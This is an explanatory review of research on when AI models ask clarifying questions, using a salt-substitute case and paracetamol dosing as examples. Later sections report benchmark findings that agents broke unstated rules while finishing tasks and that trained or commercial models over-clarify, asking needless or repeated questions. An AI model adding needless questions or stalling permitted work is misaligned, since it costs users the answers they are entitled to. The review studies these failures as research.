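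The assistant can also answer first and then ask one question. This saves the user from waiting, but many people never reply. In another of the studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, the assistant gave long answers with questions at the end or in the middle, and only one person in ten answered any of them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". When the same researchers had used shorter answers, nine people in ten replied. Since some users will leave after the answer, it has to be safe for all the likely purposes. For example, the assistant should ask whether the request is about food before it names bromide.

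Finally, the assistant may already know the purpose from earlier conversations. If a user who has spent a month asking for low-sodium recipes asks about salt substitutes, they probably want one for food. But memories go out of date when a pregnancy ends or a patient stops taking a medicine, and sometimes another person, such as the user's teenage son, is typing. Users can't correct a memory they can't see, so it is safer for the assistant to mention the one it is using: "You told me in May that you have kidney disease, so I've left out potassium." Using the memory saves users from repeating something private, although some may be unsettled that the assistant remembers it.

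### Three replies to the salt question

Suppose a user types "what can I use instead of sodium chloride?" and nothing else. A conditional answer might read:

> It depends on what it's for. In food, you can use herbs, lemon juice or a shop-bought salt substitute. Most salt substitutes contain potassium chloride, so it's best to check with a doctor first if you have kidney disease or take medicine for your heart or blood pressure. For melting ice, you can use calcium chloride, and for a water softener, potassium chloride pellets. For a chemical reaction, the right substitute depends on whether you need the sodium or the chloride. You shouldn't eat products sold for these other uses.

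With a stated assumption, the reply could be:

> I'm assuming you want to cut down on sodium in your food. You could try herbs, lemon juice or a shop-bought salt substitute. Most substitutes contain potassium chloride, so it's safest to check with a doctor first if you have kidney disease or take medicine for your heart or blood pressure. If it's for something else, the answer will be different, so I'd need to know what it's for.

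An answer followed by one question would be the shortest of the three:

> Potassium chloride is the closest match for most uses. It's important to check with a doctor before eating it if you have kidney disease or take medicine for your heart or blood pressure. Is this for food or something else? Some other substitutes are poisonous to eat.

All three replies would help a cook who wants less sodium. Someone with an icy path gets the right product immediately from the conditional answer, but has to write again after the stated assumption. The third reply gives that person something that works but isn't the best choice. It is also the riskiest reply for a person with bad kidneys who reads only the first sentence.

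None of the replies mentions bromide, so none would have given the man with bromism the idea of using it. But he wanted to avoid chloride, so he would have rejected potassium chloride and kept looking. An assistant can learn more from a correction when it states its guess more precisely. Asking whether his request was about food wouldn't have revealed his worry about chloride, but the stated assumption might have, because it names sodium. He might well have replied that sodium wasn't the problem, and the assistant could then have told him why his body needs chloride.

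The conditional answer is probably still the best of the three for this wording. People thinking about dinner usually say "salt", so "sodium chloride" makes a laboratory or a water softener more likely. If the user had typed "salt", food would be a safe enough guess, and a reply that stated that assumption would take less time to read than the conditional answer.

### When the question has to come first

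None of these forms works for a request such as "How much paracetamol can I give for a fever?" The word "give" suggests that the medicine is for someone else, perhaps a child, but the user hasn't said who. The right dose depends on the person's age, sometimes their weight, the strength of the product, and what they have already taken, including cold remedies that contain paracetamol.

A conditional answer would have to cover every combination. Eight age groups and two strengths of liquid would already give 16 doses to choose from, and the reader may be a tired parent in the middle of the night. Medicine leaflets do print tables like this, but each leaflet is for one product of known strength. Stating an assumption is worse, because a parent looking for a number can easily miss "assuming this is for an adult" next to it. A warning that doses differ for children doesn't supply the dose. The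 assistant also can't answer first and ask later, because no dose is both useful for an adult and safe for a baby.

The assistant should ask who the medicine is for, as a British pharmacy assistant would. Its reply can still include advice that applies to everyone, such as not combining paracetamol with another product that contains it. If the user mentions an overdose or a child who is struggling to breathe, the assistant should tell them to get emergency help before asking any questions.

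Long tasks can also require a question first, even if nobody's health is at risk. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may spend 30 minutes on a research report that the user didn't want. A request for a report about "deep research agents" could come from a product manager who cares only about commercial products. Covering everything would take far more searching, and the manager would have to look through the report for the relevant parts.

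### How to word a question

"Could you provide more details about your intended use case?" is almost useless because it leaves the user to work out which details matter. A better question for the salt request would be "Is this for food, or for something like cleaning or a chemistry experiment? Some substitutes that work in a lab are poisonous to eat." The user can answer in a word and see why the assistant is asking.

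It helps to ask one question at a time. *Towards Better Health Conversations* cites earlier research that found two questions joined together harder to answer concisely. Luo and colleagues gave their agent full marks for the form of its message if it asked one question, half marks for two and none for more. They based this on their own judgement of what users would like and didn't test it on people. Users' tastes probably differ. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how well models adapt to individual users, describes one kind of user who likes a best guess followed by exactly one question and another who enjoys two or three quick ones. The first reply may also make the next question unnecessary. If the paracetamol is for an adult, for example, the assistant may not have to ask about weight.

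Choices make a question easier to answer, and the exact number seems to matter little. In Zamani and colleagues' data, questions with two options got slightly fewer clicks than those with three, four or five, which did about equally well. Choosing the right options is harder. Three trained judges rated only 6.4% of a sample of Bing's questions as good overall, mostly because they could think of something a searcher might want that the options didn't cover. An assistant should therefore leave room for "something else". People were also more likely to click on options that were longer or further to the left, so the order of the choices can sway the answer. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the agent stops and offers the user a set of options to confirm how they want to work.

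Giving a reason for a question makes it longer but easier to accept. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which users felt they had to make less effort when a chatbot explained what it hadn't understood and offered options. The extra length needn't put users off. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that clarifying questions in search tended to be more useful when they were longer or focused on a particular aspect of the topic. A reason also shows the user that the assistant is asking in order to help, which matters most when the subject is a poison or a drug.

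The user should be able to say "I don't know" or "I'd rather not say" and still get an answer. For the salt question, the assistant can then give the conditional answer. For the paracetamol question, it has no safe dose to give, so it should explain why and send the user to the leaflet or a pharmacist.

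## Whether models notice missing information and ask about it

An assistant that answers without asking may not have noticed that information was missing, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. The user sees the same reply either way, but in the first case the model needs to get better at spotting gaps, and in the second it needs to learn to act on them. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by asking a model whether a question is ambiguous and, separately, asking it the question to see how it responds.

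### Calling a question ambiguous and answering it anyway

In *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026), Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie did this with 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA collection, which labels 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. "Who played Annie?" is a typical ambiguous question, because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

Ten models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families took part in three settings:

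- The model answered each question, and the researchers checked whether the answer was right.
- The model judged whether each question was ambiguous.
- Another model read the replies to the questions and recorded whether each one gave an answer, refused or asked for clarification. A reply could do more than one of these.

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when they had to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But when they had to answer the ambiguous questions, most models gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and none asked for clarification on more than 5%. The table shows five of the models.

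| Model | Ambiguous questions it recognised | Clear questions it wrongly called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

The models did not reliably distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o caught most of the ambiguous questions partly because it called most questions ambiguous. Each model's average score across the ambiguous and clear sets, weighted equally, was between 51% and 62%, while random guessing would score 50%. The models rarely asked for clarification, and their requests were poorly targeted. Claude Haiku asked slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones.

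GPT-4o called most of the questions ambiguous, rightly or wrongly, but asked for clarification on almost none of them. The set-up may have widened this gap between judging and asking, because the researchers told the models to answer directly, an instruction chat users rarely give.

Su and Cardie also ran the tests with Wikipedia passages attached to each question. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but Claude Haiku asked about only 2.4% of those questions, down from 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet about 0.3%, down from 2.3%. GPT-4o recognised 62% of the ambiguous questions, down from 80%. The researchers think the models took the passages as a sign that the question had an answer. An assistant that searches the web before replying may therefore ask less, even though it can't learn from a page about the industrial uses of bromide why this user wants it.

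Models may also hold information about a user's wishes that never shows in their replies. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) looked for it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. When users hadn't said whether they wanted recognition or an evaluation, probes for telling the two apart scored 0.87 to 0.95 across six models, compared with 0.65 for a method based only on which words appeared. However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and the evidence that models didn't act on the wish they had inferred was weaker when the user hadn't stated it.

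### Models released in 2026

Su and Cardie tested models from 2025 or earlier. More recent models seem to ask somewhat more often, but still not much. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 requests sent to a commercial AI assistant. More than half lacked critical information, and models asked a question about fewer than 11% of those. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones.

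The models didn't necessarily need to ask about the other 89%, because a conditional answer or a stated assumption would often have been enough. A count of questions doesn't include either of these.

Agents that carry out tasks have more reason to ask, because a wrong guess can waste a lot of work. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has six incomplete versions of each of 48 computing and office tasks. In these versions, the goal, the context or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) are either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools). The table shows how often the agents asked for information or permission.

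| What was unclear | Asked when it was ambiguous | Asked when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Agents can tell that something is missing when they have no goal, but a task with a missing rule looks complete to them. They finished the work in 77.5% of the runs with missing constraints, and in every one of those runs they broke a rule they hadn't seen. Nothing in the bare chloride question looks incomplete either. Some of the rules were nearly impossible to guess, though. In a scheduling task, agents who weren't given the rule were told to use any validation material that appeared useful, then marked down for opening it.

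Even with no goal, the agents asked a question in fewer than a third of runs. Huang and colleagues examined 141 runs with no goal by GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. In 112 of them, the agent left the work unfinished but broke no rule. It had asked a question in 55 of those 112 runs and had not in the other 57.

A model's measured rate of asking depended heavily on its harness, the software around it. Averaged over the same five models, agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three.

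Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the researchers used the same agents' results on the complete tasks to estimate how much replies would have helped. With the goal missing, replies would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. With constraints missing, they would have raised it only from 0% to 3.2%, because so few agents asked.

Results on programming tests are similar. Nearly all the models in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked fewer questions than an unclear task required, and more reasoning did not make them ask more. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than most, but many of them were not about the unclear part of the task.

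Models can ask many questions in other settings, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in the planning tests described earlier, where a person had the missing facts. They may be much more likely to ask when the set-up makes it obvious that someone is there to answer.

### When the model knows only one of the answers

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, argue that ambiguity depends on the model as well as the question. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both films has to choose between two answers, but one that knows only the 2016 film can only answer Johansson, even if the user meant the 1967 film.

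By their definition, a question needs clarifying when its plausible readings lead to different answers that the model can reliably give. If the model has two or more reliable answers, it should ask which reading the user meant. If it has only one, it should give that answer, and if it has none, it should say that it doesn't know. This resembles the value-of-information rule, under which a clarifying question is worthless if every reply would lead to the same answer.

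The researchers' method, CircleClar, estimates which answers a model can reliably give:

1. It asks the model six times to list every answer that could be correct, and pools the lists.
2. For each answer on the list, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer is right, for example by adding "in the 1967 animated film".
3. The model answers the rewritten question ten times. CircleClar keeps the original answer if the model comes back to it at least six times.
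4. The number of answers left decides whether the model should ask, answer or admit that it doesn't know.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues tested CircleClar with four models, including GPT-5.5, on AmbigQA questions and ambiguous database requests. In 7 of 12 combinations of model and test, CircleClar was more accurate than the alternatives at identifying the answers a model could give. It helped small models most. On a corrected set of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 68.9 out of 100 with CircleClar and 68.5 when the researchers asked it once for a list of possible answers. An older method that they had adapted for the task scored 77.9.

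CircleClar was also the best way to decide whether to ask, answer or abstain in most settings. Putting the same rule in a model's instructions brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask when ambiguity got in the way. So making a model, at least a small one, write out the possible answers before it decides may help.

The definition works better for questions about film trivia than for questions about poisons. Suppose a model can name bromide as a replacement for chloride in some chemical processes, and can infer that the user might want something to eat, but can't name a safe substitute for that. It has only one answer to give, so under the rule it should answer "bromide". CircleClar also gives every answer equal weight, however unlikely or dangerous it is. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times will also pass the check.

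While preparing their corrected questions, the researchers found many faults in AmbigQA's labels. For example, "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" is labelled ambiguous, but it only has two parts. Some of the models' apparent mistakes in Su and Cardie's judging test may therefore be due to wrong labels.

### Goals the user never mentioned

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, come closer to addressing unstated purpose. They imagine a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees, but the customer wanted it to pay by credit card at the end of the month. The request was clear, but the customer had assumed the chatbot knew when and how to pay.

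Their experiment uses planning puzzles instead of banking. In each puzzle, a person wants a robot to achieve several goals, such as stacking certain blocks or delivering certain packages, but the robot's list includes only some of them. A language model is given that list, the person's mistaken beliefs about the starting position, and the plan the person expects the robot to follow, and has to work out the full list of goals. The plan offers clues because it includes steps that would be pointless if the robot's list were complete.

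None of the models asked a question without being told to. This is weak evidence about how they behave in chat, because the instructions called for a final answer and included nothing to suggest that anyone would reply. When told to write questions, Mistral Small averaged six per puzzle, Qwen3.5 four and Gemma 4 two, though Mistral's figure comes from only one of the five kinds of puzzle.

Fewer than 20% of Qwen's questions were purely about the person's goals. Such a question might be whether the robot should move every package or only a few. The rest were about how the plan fitted the goals. For example, Qwen asked whether the person wanted the robot to photograph something, given that the plan included calibrating a camera for it. Sikes and Sreedharan treat questions about the plan as a separate category, but these are arguably the better questions, because in them Qwen offers the person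 a specific guess, as the railway clerk did with "The train to Windsor?", and shows where the guess came from.

Asking questions improved results in some puzzles and worsened them in others. Gemma identified exactly the right goals in 13% of the block-stacking puzzles without asking and 42% after asking. Qwen's success rate in puzzles about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37% after asking. Qwen was also about three times as likely to add goals the user didn't have after it asked questions. Some of the problem came from the simulated user, which sometimes gave false information and at other times listed all the goals, leaving the model nothing to work out.

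### What happens over a whole conversation

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat rather than responses to artificial instructions. It found that the models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs.

That comparison is between users and assistants, who have different jobs. The researchers also studied conversations in which a person played the assistant, and those people clarified in only 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models.

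Shaikh and colleagues count a question as a clarification if it clears up something the other person said, and as a follow-up if it builds on what they said and seeks more. "What will you use it for?" could be either, and the researchers at first disagreed about how to separate the two. Users sent about 16 times as many follow-ups as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. Instead of asking, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant.

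In the ChatGPT logs, users had a 12% chance of having to correct the model or restate a request at the start of a conversation, and a 30% chance if they had just had to do so. This doesn't show that the first misunderstanding caused the second, because hard requests probably cause misunderstandings throughout a conversation.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks in two ways, either with complete instructions at once or with the details spread over several turns of a simulated conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average when the details came gradually. The drop came mostly from lower reliability, as models could still do a task well but did so less consistently. Once a model went wrong, it did not recover.

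These results are a problem for the policy of answering first and letting the user correct a wrong guess, which works only if the correction fixes the later answers. If the model's first guess keeps affecting them, asking a question at the start is more useful than a count of turns would suggest. Users may get better answers by starting a new conversation with everything in one message.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. A method they designed to close that gap significantly reduced the drop. The models Laban and Hayashi tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may have changed.

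### Coding agents that stop and ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and finds that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agent also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Many of these stops had little to do with missing information about what the user wanted. Of the stops, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 35% to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 12% to request passwords or access, and 11% to get approval. Offering a choice can reveal a user's purpose, since people often explain why they prefer one approach, but the categories don't show how often that happened.

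Claude Code also works in conditions that encourage asking. By default, the user must approve each action, and its planning mode may prompt questions. Anthropic acknowledges that this mode may have affected the results, and that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Claude itself sorted the stops into categories. More importantly, the data cover only the occasions when Claude asked, so they can't be used to estimate how often it guessed when it should have asked, which Huang and colleagues designed their tasks to measure.

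### Most tests are about meaning

Little of this evidence bears directly on the salt case. To study how models explain ambiguity, Su and Cardie sorted it into six types: an unspecified time, an unspecified place, an unclear scope, wording with two senses, several people or things with one name, and several versions of one work. They also included an "other" category, but none for uncertainty about what the user will do with the answer, so "What can replace chloride?" would probably count as a clear question.

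A model could therefore do very well on AmbigQA and still give a cook the answer meant for a chemist, because it could check every word of the chloride question for a second meaning and find none. One AmbigQA question, "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?", comes close to depending on the asker's purpose, since the answer is different for a botanist and a cook, but the wrong answer would harm no one.

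Zhang and colleagues' test, VagueBench, covers more than double meanings and separates requests with an unclear intent from those with missing details. "Intent" here means the task the user wants done. "Help me work on this text" has an unclear intent because the user might want a translation or a summary. A request for a summary has a clear intent in this sense, even if it doesn't say whether the summary is for an exam or a court case. Zhang and colleagues list the intended use of a laptop among the things a buyer may leave out, but they treat it as one more detail, like the budget. HealthBench similarly rewards questions about missing details in general and has no separate score for questions about purpose.

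*XYBench*, which includes the example of the person driving a screw with a hammer, is about the purpose of a request, but it only covers users with a misconception. *AURA* (2026) uses 100 questions whose literal wording hides what the user needs. A system that took the questions literally met 22% of the needs, an ordinary agent met 73%, and an agent that first guessed the user's intent met 80%. But guessing the intent lowered results by about nine percentage points on the questions that hid an unspoken goal. The agents could use tools to look for clues, so the results don't show whether they would have known to ask the user.

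### What a test of purpose could look like

A test of whether models ask about purpose could take real requests in which people say what the answer is for and delete only that part. VagueBench uses a similar method, turning "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" into "Help me work on this article" and recording what was removed. The new test could, for example, turn "What can replace chloride in my diet?" into "What can replace chloride?"

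Pu and colleagues discarded shortened tasks of this kind because each was complete in itself. A test of whether models ask about a request's purpose should keep them.

A test of whether models ask what a request is for would need experts in each subject to confirm that some requests have at least two plausible purposes and that the best answer depends on the purpose. It would also need requests where asking is pointless, because otherwise a model could pass by always asking.

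| Request | Does the model need to learn the purpose? | Replies that should score well |
|---|---|---|
| "What can replace chloride?" | Yes | A question about purpose, or an answer that is safe and useful for both the cook and the chemist |
| "What can replace chloride in my diet?" | No, the user has stated it | An answer about food, with no question about purpose |
| "How many grams are in a cup of flour?" | No, it hardly affects the answer | An immediate answer |

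The researchers would send each request to the model several times, with a different hidden purpose each time. People would make better users than a simulator, since they sometimes misunderstand a question or decline to answer it. The score would depend on whether the user got an answer that suited the purpose. A dangerous answer would carry a larger penalty than a useless one, and each question would carry a small penalty. A good conditional answer could then score higher than a question, as it should.

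To test separately whether the model notices missing information, the researchers would ask it in another conversation whether the purpose of each request could change the answer. If it answers yes for the chloride request but names only bromide when given the request itself, it has recognised the problem and failed to act on it. If it answers no, getting it to ask about purpose more reliably won't help until it has learned more about bromide.

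The chloride question would no longer be a good test item, because newspapers and websites covered the bromism case widely. A recent model may warn about bromide because it was trained on that coverage, and still miss the same problem elsewhere. The test would need less famous examples. For instance, someone who asks "What can replace glycerine?" could be icing a cake or making antifreeze, and ethylene glycol works well in antifreeze but is poisonous to eat.

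## How models are trained to ask

In the last stage of training a chat model, developers usually train it on people's preferences. Raters read a conversation, compare two or more possible next replies and pick the best. Training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like the ones they picked. The raters don't see how the conversation would have continued, so they don't see the better answer that a clarifying question could lead to.

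### Why a complete-looking answer wins

Suppose ten people ask an AI assistant what can replace glycerine. Nine are making antifreeze and one is icing a cake. The assistant could name ethylene glycol, which works in antifreeze but is poisonous to eat, or it could ask whether the substitute is for food. A rater who sees only these two replies will probably choose the first, because it is accurate and complete, while the second doesn't name a substitute. But asking lets the assistant give all ten people the right answer on the next turn, whereas the first reply is right for only nine.

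Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this kind of comparison is why models guess instead of asking. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for this in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. In UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data, they found a question in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. They then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on this data and had it play the supporter in conversations about emotional problems. The longer they trained it, the less closely the timing of its questions matched that of human supporters.

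UltraFeedback is synthetic, so it can't show what human raters like. But models trained on human ratings also asked fewer questions and acknowledged what people had said less often. The finding is mostly about follow-up questions, which fell from 20% to 16% of Mistral's replies. Requests for clarification made up less than 1% both before and after training.

### Raters who don't know who is asking

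Raters have a similar problem when they compare two answers. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants may suit most people but not someone with high blood pressure, and the rater doesn't know whether the person asking has it.

The researchers drew on existing tests of chat models for 1,881 requests that needed more context. Language models wrote follow-up questions for each request and chose a consistent set of answers. One answer might be that the coffee drinker has hypertension. People and language models then compared pairs of replies, with and without this context. The table shows how often they preferred each of two models. The rest were ties.

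| Who knew the context | Human raters: GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model raters: GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Raters only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Raters and the two models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

Model raters reversed their ranking of GPT-4o and Gemini when they were told about the user, even though neither model had seen that context when replying. The model raters' rankings reversed for all three pairs of models in the study, though one pair had been almost level. Human raters reversed their ranking of GPT-4o and Gemini only when the two models also had the context and could adapt their replies, so the reversal may reflect GPT-4o's skill at using context more than any change in the raters' standards. The human results are also less certain because they cover only 100 requests per pair.

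In a study by Malaviya and colleagues, raters who knew the context of a request were less likely to give style, length or tone as the reason for their preference. Without that context, a rater may prefer a reply because it is well written or because it suits the user they imagine. The study shows that knowing the context can change which answer a rater prefers. It doesn't measure a bias against asking, because raters never compared an answer with a clarifying question.

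### Letting the conversation run before scoring it

Simply telling a model to ask more questions works badly. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask when necessary, the share of its replies that were follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for human supporters. The questions also often came at the wrong moments. Researchers have therefore tried to change the training itself, rewarding a question based on the conversation that follows it.

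*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) was an early method for training a model to ask questions. A small model received everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and could question a second model playing a character, such as the owner of a bistro in Brooklyn. GPT-4 was given the character's details and wrote an ideal answer for them. *STaR-GATE* ran ten conversations for each request, kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, and trained the small model on it. After two rounds of this training, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's 72% of the time.

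Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to short factual questions, many of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" Their training works as follows:

1. Each correct answer gets its own simulated user. For the Annie question, there would be one user for each film.
2. The model drafts six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question, and a model answers in light of the reply.
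4. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer's score is the share who wanted that answer. If there is a tie, the direct answer wins.
5. Training makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

The researchers also trained models that always ask, and compared ranking their questions by the outcome score above with a baseline, an existing scoring model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The table gives results out of 100 for a measure that combines how many of the expected answers the system gave and how many of its answers were right.

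| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, questions ranked as single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask, trained on outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking questions by outcome added about five points, but the models learned what to ask better than when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask for clarification agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random.

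Some of the improvement may also come from hints in the simulated user's replies. Llama 3's score on questions with only one correct answer rose from 31.2 to 42.9, though there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user knew the right answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained it, but a reply can hint at an answer without stating it. GPT-4 played the users in the final test, and no people took part.

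### CollabLLM and its 201 writers

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this approach to longer tasks: writing documents, writing code and solving maths problems. For each reply the model might give, a user simulator with a hidden goal continues the conversation for a few turns. The score of the resulting conversation is roughly

success at the task − a charge for length + a mark for interactivity.

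The penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. A reply's reward is the average score of the conversations that could follow it.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also deletes common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another asks how the user wants the text split. The code scored higher when each reply was rated only on its own helpfulness, but the question scored much higher when the rating took the next two turns into account.

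The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with the original model, both with and without a prompt encouraging it to ask. One trained version scored 36.8 on documents, 13.0 on code and 16.5 on maths, while the prompted model scored 35.0, 11.0 and 12.5. The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5%, but that is relative to low starting scores. The interactivity score on documents rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, as expected for a model trained to increase it.

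Unlike Zhang and colleagues, the researchers tested their model on people, paying 201 of them to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the ordinary model. It also saved time compared with the prompted model. One participant said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over".

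This is good evidence that people like writing with a model trained this way. But each participant had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show how many would have left when they got a question instead of a draft.

### Questions before a long research task

A research agent has more reason to ask first because it may work for half an hour. IntentRL, a method Luo and colleagues developed in 2026, trains a small model to question the user. Another model then rewrites the request to include the user's answers and passes it to a separate research agent.

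The training data came from 50 research tasks, each with a detailed marking scheme. A language model cut each task down to a vague request and kept the deleted details as things to find out. It also looked for preferences that were implied by the marking scheme but missing from the task, such as a focus on market trends. Another model arranged the possible questions in a graph, because some make sense only after the user has answered others. The researchers followed different paths through the graph to turn the 50 tasks into 371 practice conversations, with 2,347 turns in total.

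Training has two stages. The first uses only the practice conversations, and the second adds conversations between the first-stage model and a user simulator. A question earns up to two points for how closely its wording matches a detail the model should uncover next, and up to one more for asking one thing at a time. In the second stage, a repeated or irrelevant question loses points, and the penalty grows each time.

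The model trained with IntentRL asked up to nine questions per task. The paper defines its two main measures inconsistently, but its discussion is consistent with 36% of the questions matching a hidden detail and the questions together uncovering 27% of the details. The corresponding figures were 11% and 7% for a questioning module that followed OpenAI's guidelines. When OpenAI's research agent wrote the reports, their average score was 36.6 without questions, 40.3 with that module and 44.9 with IntentRL.

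These gains probably overstate the benefit to real users. The researchers had deleted many of the details that the model then recovered. Other details came from the marking scheme, so the simulated user effectively told the agent how its report would be marked. When the researchers used the original, complete requests, the mark rose only from 45.2 to 46.8. On a separate test with profiles of real users, reports from all four research agents suited the user somewhat better. But a language model answered the questions in all of these tests, and a person might not be willing to answer nine.

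### Asking when models disagree

The other 2026 method, *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026), ties asking to a measurement of uncertainty. The idea is that different models will give similar answers to a clear request and different answers to an unclear one. The researchers used this to create about 10,000 training examples without human labels:

1. Five different models answer the request. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Entropy is 0 if all five agree. If four agree and one differs, it is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. The threshold for asking is 0.45, so one dissenting model is enough to reach it.
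2. Another model reads the request and judges whether essential information is missing. If this judgement conflicts with the entropy, as it did for 52% of the training examples, a further model decides.
3. If the request needs a question, a model writes three, each about a different missing detail, and imagines the user's reply to each.
4. The five models answer again with each reply in hand. The question that reduces entropy most goes into the training data.

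Llama 3.1 8B first learned to imitate these examples. It then produced four outputs for each request and earned a reward for those that best matched the decision in the data. After training, it works without the other models. The table shows how often it was right about whether a request needed a clarifying question. ClariLM, an earlier method, used about 120,000 examples.

| Test | Requests that need a question | Untrained model | ClariLM | CLAIM |
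|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM's own test | 62% | 61.4% | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| IN3 (tasks for agents) | 88% | 78.7% | 89.7% | 87.0% |
| CLAMBER (general requests) | 50% | 54.9% | 64.2% | 65.2% |

CLAIM roughly matched ClariLM with a twelfth of the data. A model that asked every time would have scored 88% on IN3, which makes CLAIM's result there less impressive. Experts and ordinary users preferred CLAIM's replies to those of most other models, but they compared only single replies, so the comparison did not test whether the questions led to better answers.

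Disagreement between models is also a poor indicator of danger. If all five name bromide as the replacement for chloride, the entropy is 0, and only the second check could detect that the purpose is missing. A request for gift ideas would probably produce five different lists, but a bad guess would do almost no harm.

### How the training goes wrong

A model can learn to ask questions about every request. When Andukuri and colleagues trained their model only on good questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. They fixed this by also training it on its own answers. Training it on GPT-4's ideal answers instead taught it to make up facts about the user, because those answers used details about the user that weren't in the conversation.

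Even successful training adds needless questions. On a separate test, Wu and colleagues found that their model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Commercial models can also ask needless questions. Pu and colleagues used a language model to check the questions that agents asked during office tasks, and it rated GPT-5.2 as over-clarifying in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

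Models also ask for information the user has already given, as one of the CollabLLM participants complained. Luo and colleagues saw this after their first stage of training, when the model repeated similar questions even after the simulated user had objected. The practice conversations contained only good questions, so the model had no examples of recovering from a bad one. The second stage made repetition much rarer.

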